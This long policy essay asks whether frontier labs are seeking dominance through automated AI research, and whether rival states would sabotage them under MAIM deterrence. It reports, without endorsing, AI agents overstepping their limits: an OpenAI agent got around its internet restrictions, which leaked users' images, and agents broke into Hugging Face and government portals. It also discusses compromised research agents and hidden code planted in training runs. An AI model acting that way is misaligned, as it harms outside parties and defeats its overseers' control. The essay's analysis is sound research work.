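The American and Chinese governments hope that their companies will stay ahead, but a company can help its country get ahead without wanting to dominate anyone. A superintelligence bid in the strict sense requires wanting power that rivals could not resist, and no frontier lab appears to have said that it wants this. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest in January 2025, when he wrote that the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one. He has since called for slower progress, provided that China does not take the lead.

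### Amodei's unipolar world

Hendrycks and Khoja quote half a sentence from Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* as evidence that the labs are planning for a recursion, but the whole essay is a better guide to his aim. He wrote it just after DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, to argue that the release did not weaken the case for American limits on chip sales to China.

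He argued that bigger training runs reliably produce better models, and that companies spend the savings from cheaper methods on smarter models. He therefore expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips, and in his view only export controls could stop China from getting them too.

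If China got the chips, both countries would have powerful AI, which Amodei called a bipolar world. He doubted that it would stay balanced, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. He was unsure how long this unipolar world would last, but he saw "at least the possibility" that AI systems would help make smarter ones, making the lead durable.

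Amodei clearly preferred the unipolar world and thought automated research might prolong it. This is much weaker evidence that Anthropic wanted dominance for itself, because the lead he described belonged to a group of countries in which several competing companies had the chips. In a footnote, he added that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, and that the goal was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance.

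404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* read the essay as an ultimatum, a choice between a world dominated by an American AI and one dominated by a Chinese AI. That reading omits Amodei's hedges, but officials in Beijing might well share it. He described no outcome in which the two countries stayed level for good, and a Chinese official who accepted his reasoning would conclude that China had to get the chips or risk falling behind permanently. Amodei also wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries but worried about the government they answered to. A rival government would probably have the same worry about Anthropic.

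Hendrycks and Khoja also quote Sam Altman saying that the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different" if AI could do a decade's research in a year or a month. This remark has less to do with dominance. Altman did not mention rivals, and if every lab sped up together, none would gain a lead.

In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki expected AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. If so, the first company to automate its research could pull away from the others. But automation was not determining the pace at OpenAI by November. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reported that Pachocki attributed the company's faster progress that year mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less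 to automation. Competitors with enough money can match that investment.

### What labs keep from competitors

A lab that wanted a lasting lead would have good reason to keep its best models for AI research to itself. There is little public evidence that any lab withholds a model from competitors because the model is good at AI research, although some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to hold such models back.

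When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the model's chain of thought, which would have been useful to competitors. Pachocki writes that the main purpose was to protect the company's ability to monitor its models, and that a secondary purpose was to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Companies commonly guard products against copying, and can do so without wanting power over anyone.

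Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report of 30 November in The Straits Times, adds that the company had also delayed its own staff's full use of a frontier model. A lab that was keeping a research tool for itself would have used the model internally as soon as it could. But if the public pause outlasts the internal delay, Anthropic's researchers will have better models than anyone else for a time, whatever the reason for the pause.

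According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it would also make it harder for a foreign government to tell how far ahead a lab was.

### Profit, close rivals and copying

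The desire to make money is a simpler explanation for most of what the labs do. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and claimed a potential market of more than $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the American economy. It began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. A claim of that size is partly a sales pitch, but a company that took a large part of such a market would have a great deal of power even if it had only wanted revenue.

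Competition also gives each lab a defensive reason to automate, and Pachocki gave one for OpenAI's focus on recursive self-improvement. If every lab reasons this way, they will all automate their research for fear of falling behind, even if none of them wants dominance.

So far the race has been close. In January 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 model came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In November 2026, he wrote that American frontier labs were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on his latest essay. Both estimates are his own judgement, but if they are right, the gap hardly changed in nearly two years, while AI went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. That would mean Chinese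 labs made up for any advantage AI assistance gave the American labs.

This supports Wildeford and Delaney's doubt that one country could pull far enough ahead, because heavy use of AI in research has not been enough to open such a gap. It can't refute Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, which is about a recursion that nobody is running yet.

Dominance by one American company is less likely than dominance by the United States, because the American labs are close together. A company would have to pull away from competitors only a few months behind it, in a country where staff can change employers. The United States would gain a lead over China if any one of its labs broke away. Competition among several labs is therefore good evidence against a corporate monopoly, but it offers the Chinese government little reassurance about American dominance.

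American and Chinese labs can each catch up by copying the other. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1's preview release, and he expected American labs to adopt DeepSeek's efficient training methods just as quickly. In his September 2026 essay, he asked for stronger protection against the theft of models and for measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, which suggests he did not think American models were safe from copying.

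Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread capability further. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that Dean Ball, who by then led strategic foresight at OpenAI, thought Chinese releases such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 could undermine the leading labs' business model. A company whose competitors give away models nearly as good as its own will struggle to keep its market lead, let alone turn it into power over other countries.

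Copying might not work so well against recursive self-improvement. If a lab produced a new generation of models every few weeks, a stolen copy would soon be out of date, and the thief would have to keep stealing. A thief with enough chips could instead use the stolen model to start its own recursion. China's shortage of chips would then matter more than its ability to steal, so the export controls Amodei supports could do more than lab security to make a lead last.

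### The calls to slow down

Staff at the labs have asked for a way to slow the race, which would be odd if the labs wanted dominance regardless of the consequences. The joint statement that Amodei and others signed in July 2026 is part of a campaign called Pacing the Frontier. Inc. Russia counted 1,178 signatories from the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the statement as companies. It asked for the US government's help but did not commit any company to slow down.

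Altman told the podcast Invest Like the Best that AI development might have to slow. He said the hard part was finding a method that would neither let the largest developers shut out competitors through regulation nor look like collusion. He acknowledged that some people might be using real dangers, knowingly or not, as an argument for concentrating control of AI in a few companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder whom Freedom Bunker quotes, makes that accusation against Amodei's proposals. He argues that rules only the big labs can afford to follow would let those labs write the rules. So a slowdown could itself be a way for the largest labs to keep their lead over smaller companies, though not over other countries.

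In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei combines restraint with rivalry. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and their governments to attempt some coordination with authoritarian ones. He thought labs could do this "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Under this plan, everyone would slow down and their relative positions would stay the same. Slowing down lowers the risk that anybody loses control of an AI system, but from China's point of view, the plan also preserves a lead that China would like to end.

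He went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". This is the strongest evidence that Anthropic does not plan to run an intelligence recursion. But he also wrote that stopping AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

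Amodei also wants to stay in front for a reason other than profit or dominance. He thinks a successful company with good safety practices puts pressure on competitors to copy those practices, especially if it is leading. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to improve everyone's standards, and thinks this isn't worth doing because even Anthropic's standards are inadequate. If thezvi is right, a lab could bring about dominance while trying to make the race safer.

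Anthropic's promises have varied. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In November it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. It also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

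The length of the wait would matter a lot in a recursion. Suppose a lab normally takes six months to produce each new model, and a recursion at tenfold speed cuts this to about 18 days. If all work on the next model had to wait 14 days, each cycle would take 32 days and the lab would progress a little under six times as fast as normal. With a 90-day wait, each cycle would take 108 days and the lab would progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Older models could keep working during the wait, so it would slow the lab by less in practice. Still, Amodei's proposed law would do much more to prevent a runaway lead than the rule Anthropic has adopted.

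OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said that commercial competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. The limit would rise as confidence in safety grew, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. The report noted that the proposal was short on detail and gave governments no role.

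OpenAI suggested that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, might serve as a basis for the limit. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs because they test on different data, and that it misses gains from later stages of training and from chain-of-thought reasoning. A lab could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still gain a lead over other labs.

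### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

OpenAI has paused work as well as called for restraint. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in August, when PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the company with Meta. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after further incidents. In one of them, an agent got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot, and users' images leaked. OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position, 凤凰网 reported.

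OpenAI's figures show how little a narrow restriction can slow a lab. On 7 August, the company moved work on Astra into more secure research environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI examined, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in those workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

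OpenAI concluded that computing power is "valuable and flexible" and will naturally shift to other uses when new controls arrive. This finding covers one week and one type of training, and the substitute work used less capable models, so it may have done less to advance the frontier. OpenAI's broader measures in July had a much larger effect. When it shut down the service its training runs depended on and restored it with tighter restrictions, computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

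Neither pause looks like the act of a company that puts winning above everything else. But a rival government could not safely treat the announcement of a pause as proof that research had slowed. It would need to know what the company was using its chips for instead. In this case, OpenAI published that information a month later.

### Intended and foreseeable dominance

Whether the labs are seeking dominance depends partly on what counts as seeking it. One test of whether somebody intends a result is whether they would consider their plan a failure without it. Suppose OpenAI builds its automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Google, Anthropic and a Chinese company do the same that month. OpenAI's investors might be disappointed, but the company would have met its stated goal, which does not include dominance over the others.

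The same question has a different answer for the chip policy that Amodei recommends. If China obtained millions of advanced chips, the policy would have failed by his own account, however well Anthropic's business was doing. He wants an American lead in order to prevent Chinese dominance, but a government that adopted the policy for his reasons would still be trying to secure a commanding lead. The aim of dominance is therefore more apparent in what Amodei asks of the state than in Anthropic's own research.

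A rival might not care whether a lab is seeking dominance, because companies change their leaders and their minds, and their governments might take over what they build. On this view, it is enough that the work could foreseeably lead to dominance. Amodei has described that possibility in print, so the labs could hardly claim surprise if it happened. Pachocki has warned of an "extreme concentration of power" once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts.

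However, foreseeability alone is too broad a standard. It would cover Nvidia, which can foresee what its customers might do with its chips, and the banks that finance data centres. It would also give a lab no credit for trying to avoid dominance, so the threat of sabotage would not encourage caution. Labs have reason to worry that their work could produce a lasting lead, but with a gap of months, frequent copying and no recursive self-improvement under way, nobody has shown that this is likely.

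The law often judges such cases by recklessness. A driver who speeds through a crowded street does not want to hit anybody, but is still to blame for knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason. By analogy, a rival could ask a lab that foresees a lasting lead what it is doing to prevent one. Musk does worst by this standard, because he has predicted fully automated development at xAI by 2027, doubts that research will slow, and would let companies keep new capabilities from the public. Anthropic delays its own models but also campaigns to keep chips from China, so it is reducing one danger while trying to preserve the lead that causes the other.

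Most precautions the labs have taken are aimed at loss of control. A waiting period gives people time to study a new model, but a foreign government gains from it only if its own labs catch up in the meantime. OpenAI's proposed limit on capability would do more to prevent dominance, because a lab that reached the limit would have to wait while its rivals caught up. The limit would need to bind every leading lab in both countries, and OpenAI has not said who would enforce it.

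## Whether an announced goal justifies sabotage, and how governments have responded

OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a rival government has to decide how to interpret that plan before OpenAI carries it out. In the most comparable nuclear cases, governments paid less attention to a programme's declared aims than to how close it was to producing a weapon and how much that weapon could hurt them. In public, the United States and China have responded to each other's AI programmes with talks, chip restrictions and competing claims to leadership. Press accounts of their summits in late 2026 describe no threat against a lab.

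### From aim to act

A project to automate AI research can pass through four stages. First, the company announces a goal. It then prepares by buying chips, hiring staff and giving AI systems more of the work. The attempt begins when the company starts an intelligence recursion, and it succeeds if the recursion produces AI far beyond anyone else's. OpenAI has announced a goal and is preparing. Anthropic is preparing but has not announced a goal. Neither has published evidence of an attempt.

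Criminal law draws a similar line. In England, a person is guilty of attempting a crime only after doing something "more than merely preparatory". A man who tells his friends that he will rob a bank, and then looks up its opening hours, has not attempted a robbery. He may still change his mind, and so may OpenAI, which has not committed itself to full recursive self-improvement.

The comparison with a bank robbery fails in two ways that matter to a rival state. First, the police can arrest a robber after he succeeds, but a state that had lost its nuclear deterrent to a superintelligent rival could do nothing about it afterwards, so it has a reason to act during the attempt or late in the preparation. Second, a lab's preparations look like ordinary business.

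*Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, defines racing by conduct and motive together. A government or company races if the main purpose of its frontier AI work is to reach AGI before others. Such an actor would avoid slowing itself down and would try to slow its competitors. An announcement alone doesn't meet this definition. The paper concluded that no race was yet under way, even though some politicians already spoke as if one were.

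### Prevention and pre-emption

Supporters of MAIM have called the sabotage they propose both "preventive", in the original proposal, and "preemptive", in Hendrycks and Schmidt's article in Time. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the whole regime as AI "preemption". Preemptive action, unlike preventive action, responds to a threat that is already imminent, and the law treats the two very differently.

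The traditional test for self-defence comes from the 1840s, when the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, complained about a British raid that had destroyed an American steamboat, the *Caroline*. He wrote that the need had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still argue about how strictly to apply this, but few governments accept a general right to strike at threats that are years away. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a bomb, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

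Sabotage in response to a target date would be preventive by any reading. At the end of 2026, OpenAI's target of March 2028 was still fifteen months away, and the company had said it might fail to meet its goal. A rival would have plenty of time to ask questions, demand inspections or catch up, and it could not claim to be responding to a breach of international law.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threat on other grounds. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND had called it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence, not aggression, because the coercion comes from the state that pursues total dominance. Their argument depends on somebody actually bidding for dominance. It would justify very little against a company that could fully meet its stated goal even if its competitors met theirs in the same month.

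A frightened government might ignore the law and weigh only the expected gains and losses. Let *p* be the chance that a project, left alone, would end in its rival's dominance, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent this, *L* the loss from being dominated, and *C* the loss from the sabotage itself, including any retaliation. On this calculation, sabotage is worthwhile if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose that sabotage works half the time. If *C* is a hundredth of *L* for a covert cyberattack, the attack is worthwhile once *p* is above 2 per cent. If missile strikes on data centres risk a nuclear war, so that *C* is 40 per cent of *L*, they are worthwhile only when *p* is above 80 per cent.

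The numbers are invented, but they show why the method of sabotage matters. A published date might raise a nervous government's estimate above 2 per cent, but no announcement could raise it to 80. An announced goal is therefore most likely to provoke espionage and low-level hacking, which governments already use against one another for much weaker reasons.

### Nuclear comparisons

Chinese leaders made no secret of wanting a nuclear bomb, and the United States let them build one. The foreign minister, Chen Yi, reportedly said that China would build it even if its people had to go without trousers. In December 1960, American intelligence thought that China would probably test a bomb in 1963. American officials studied air strikes, covert sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan. In July 1963, John F. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against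 the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Nikita Khrushchev did not take up the idea.

By 1964 a State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of attacking. That September, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested on 16 October. The United States held back even though China was hostile, had declared its aim and was close to succeeding. But the Americans had thousands of warheads and could tolerate a China that had a few. They might have decided differently if they had expected the first Chinese bomb to neutralize their own arsenal, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Khoja expect of superintelligence.

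Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil can all enrich uranium, but none has a nuclear weapon. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so these countries have already done part of the work of building one. Other states tolerate this because all four have renounced nuclear weapons by treaty and let inspectors into their plants. Brazil and Argentina, which had been rivals with secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other. Like enrichment, AI-assisted research is legitimate and useful but brings whoever does it closer to something dangerous, and AI labs have no equivalent of these inspectors.

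Hendrycks and Khoja use Iran as their example. Its government denied wanting a weapon, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building one. But Iran had enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60 per cent, well above the 3 to 5 per cent that power reactors typically use and not far below the 90 per cent that weapons need. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

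| Case | Stated aim | How far along | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | A nuclear weapon | Weeks from a test | The United States considered an attack and decided against it |
| Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil | No weapon | Able to enrich uranium | Inspections |
| Iran, 2025 | No weapon | Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | Israeli and American air strikes |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | An automated research intern | Talks between governments |

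Iran was attacked even though it denied seeking nuclear weapons, while China was not attacked for its boasts. A lab that keeps quiet about its aims would be no safer than OpenAI if it got equally close to a recursion. But Iran's case is a poor guide to what China or the United States would do to each other, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The Iranian case is also a warning about what can follow an attack. After the strikes, Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, so they could no longer check what had happened to the enriched uranium. The dispute continued, and seventeen months later Trump was still raising with Xi Jinping their shared interest in keeping Iran from getting a weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

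### What a public date tells a rival

A date like March 2028 can reassure a rival, because a government secretly rushing to build superintelligence would be unlikely to publish a schedule. OpenAI has also published measurements of its progress, which foreigners can use as well as anyone. But an intelligence service can work out from the date how long it has to prepare. If officials believed that sabotage would be much harder once recursive self-improvement had begun, they might act sooner than they would have without a date.

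Beijing may be discounting the companies' announced goal as marketing. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will ever lead to superintelligence. Similarly, Michael Mazarr, who wrote the RAND critique with Rehman and Karl Mueller, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

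A reader with these views would probably treat March 2028 as one company's sales target. That could change if OpenAI keeps to its timetable, because each date it meets, as it says it did with the research intern, makes the next one harder to dismiss. If OpenAI missed a date, outsiders could not tell whether it had failed or had succeeded and kept quiet.

If announcing a goal provoked sabotage, labs would stop announcing their goals but keep working toward them, and rivals would lose one of their few sources of warning. For that reason alone, a government that wants to know what foreign labs are doing should not punish them for disclosing their plans.

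### What the American and Chinese governments have done

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

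Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said of the talks on 10 November that they were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to guard against shared risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. In their work on deterrence, Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to keep talking for much the same reason, to avoid misunderstanding.

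Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted Bessent in more detail, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and reported his statement that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

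None of these agreements, as the press reported them, covers automated AI research. Testing models before release does not cover a model that a lab uses only internally to design the next one. A promise about military decisions does not apply to the civilian data centres where recursive self-improvement would happen. An incident channel is for problems that have already occurred, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that, on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had not yet settled how it would work. The leaders were next due to meet in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

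On the same day as the agreement about military decisions, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders, at a session that Xi chaired, that the United States was the "world leader in superintelligence". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quoted him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Foreign officials can learn almost nothing from hearing Trump say "superintelligence", because he uses the word for AI in general. His remark would still be one of the clearest bids on record if declaring superintelligence as an aim were enough to make one.

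Xi has responded by appealing to other countries. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has promoted open-source models and offered help to developing countries. This looks like an attempt to limit American dominance by spreading the technology rather than by sabotage.

American policy matches both behaviors that *Against racing to AGI* attributes to a country racing to AGI. Trump refuses international limits on American AI, and his government withholds chips from China to slow its AI development. But the same policies could also be meant to protect American business and keep good hardware from China's military, so the match is at most weak evidence that the United States is racing.

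Diplomacy reveals little about covert action. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges before security researchers identified it in 2010, and it made the damage look like mechanical failure. A foreign intelligence service that corrupted some of a lab's training data would likewise want the lab to blame a bug. So outsiders can see only that governments have refrained from open attacks and open threats, and governments might be less restrained in secret.

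Three explanations would fit this visible restraint. Perhaps nobody has crossed a line that would provoke a response, or rivals can't tell whether anybody has. States also may not behave as MAIM predicts, whatever they see.

### Whether anybody could see the line

The simplest explanation for the absence of sabotage is that no lab has started a recursion. MAIM would predict restraint in that case, but so would almost any other theory of how states behave. The absence of sabotage is therefore weak evidence either way.

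Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why rivals might not recognise the moment for sabotage.

- **Misleading indicators.** Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models.
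- **Speed.** A breakthrough might arrive and take effect before foreign intelligence had understood it.
- **Dispersal.** At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, and several of them work at more than one site.
- **The dangers of spying.** Agents who monitor a rival's progress can also steal it, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as an attack.

Arnold worries that American analysts could err in either direction. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was about to pull ahead, or they might learn of a new model design too late. He adds that each side might think the other was about to strike and decide to strike first.

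False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose an intelligence service watches twelve labs, one of which has started a recursion, and judges each lab correctly nine times out of ten. On average it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.1 false ones, so any given alarm is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Before any lab has started a recursion, every alarm is false. A government that attacked on every alarm would mostly attack labs that had not started a recursion.

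History supports Arnold's concern. In August 1964, American intelligence estimated that China would probably not test a bomb until after the end of the year, partly because analysts thought it lacked enough plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb within two months, at a site American satellites had already photographed.

Outsiders have even less information about automated research. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on it from the labs, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes evidence that comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. Several jurisdictions have passed transparency rules for frontier AI, but CSET observes that these do not focus on how far research has been automated. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports in the autumn of 2026 provide more information about those two companies, but the companies set the terms of disclosure themselves.

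Automation may also open a new route for spies and saboteurs. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI agents doing research inside a lab have insider-level access to its most sensitive code, data and models, and that somebody who compromised an agent could subtly influence later systems. The more research a lab hands to agents, the more a foreign intelligence service could learn or damage by taking one over. Delaney points out that a rival might not even need to succeed, because if it merely claimed to have planted hidden code in a training run, the lab's government might hesitate to trust the resulting model with military work.

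Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Without it, they argue, frightened states would be guessing at one another's progress with no agreed signals, whereas MAIM at least adds inspections, transparency and a ladder of small responses. They also expect a recursion to be slow enough for rivals to notice.

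The reply has some merit, but the inspections do not exist yet. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to set them up only under pressure from the threat of sabotage. Until then, that threat depends on espionage, so Arnold's objection fully applies.

### Whether states behave as MAIM predicts

The RAND critics doubt that better visibility would make MAIM work. In Mazarr's summary, the threat is not credible because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state close to superintelligence would also have a strong reason to hurry, because getting there first could let it stop its rival from attacking. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that each side would watch the other with an "intensity verging on paranoia" and that small misreadings could start a war.

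Mazarr also disputes the view of superintelligence that the threat depends on. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and thinks many of its benefits would take years to reach factories and armies. If he is right, no country would gain total power at a single moment, and no government would have to choose between attacking at once and submitting. He noted that, despite the pace of investment in both countries, "neither side seems to be thinking this way".

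Mazarr instead expected several separate dangers, including AI systems that caused harm on their own. He made that prediction before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. The two governments responded by agreeing on an incident channel. This modest step fits Mazarr's account better than it fits a contest for monopoly. It is also consistent with MAIM, as long as nobody has started a recursion.

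Other specialists in deterrence share some of the RAND critics' scepticism. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea of a disarming strike against a rival's superintelligence project as an example of hype about military AI, which she associates especially with people in the AI sector.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the RAND critics, like Arnold, are largely describing the dangers of any race to superintelligence. They think intelligence agencies and military hackers already understand the stakes, and routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. They concede that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

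The last reply makes MAIM difficult to test, because its defenders can attribute government inaction now to norms that have not caught up and count later action as confirmation. The prediction would need to indicate when the norms should change to be informative, and the strongest candidate is the point at which a lab visibly starts a recursion.

Delaney has tried to quantify the disagreement for the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months. He thinks it 60 per cent likely that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would slow the development of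 superintelligence.

The estimates are personal judgements. Delaney finds the strategic case for sabotage strong and is unsure mainly because governments may find it hard to do something so far outside normal conduct. He also thinks China may believe it can catch up quickly by copying, and so have no need to attack. By this estimate, even if a lab does pull ahead, a state probably won't sabotage it.

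Some of the RAND critics have proposed an alternative. Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each kept up in AI, watched the other closely and made its own society harder to hurt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour making the AI industry resilient, an idea they draw from how the nuclear balance stabilised during the Cold War. Resilience would deter attacks by making them futile, whereas MAIM's threat works only while data centres remain vulnerable.

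### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Those opposing recommendations offer one way to test whether a government accepts MAIM before any recursion begins. Delaney lists policies that would suit a government that did, such as putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see in. A government that meant to race regardless would harden its data centres, spread training over many sites and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. Some of this is visible in construction plans and official doctrine. Companies also choose remote sites for cheap land and power, so official statements about why a site is exposed would be better evidence than the site itself.

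The agenda of the US–China dialogue would be another sign of whether the two governments see automated AI research as a threat to their survival. Governments that feared AI recursively improving itself would ask how far the other side's labs had automated their research and what AI they were using internally. If the talks stay on military decisions, incidents and testing before release, either the two governments do not see such a threat or they are unwilling to discuss it. Bessent's account of the agenda is weak evidence for the RAND view, since officials may raise their most sensitive concerns in private.

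The best test would be a credible public report that a lab had crossed the line. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to admit might one day find that agents were doing most of its research and nobody could refuse the results. If Beijing had been waiting for a lab to cross the line, it would protest, threaten or interfere soon afterwards. If it had held back because it couldn't see what labs were doing, it might already have been demanding access, and a report it trusted would change its behaviour where rumours had not. If the RAND critics are right, China would believe the report and respond by buying chips, copying the model and protecting its own networks.

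Later disclosures could overturn all three explanations for governments' restraint. Historians learned how seriously the US government had considered attacking China's nuclear programme only when it released its records decades later. If similar records, or a lab's own investigators, showed that a state had been corrupting training runs in 2026, the question would be whether the saboteurs had been provoked by a lab's published goals or by something they had found inside it.
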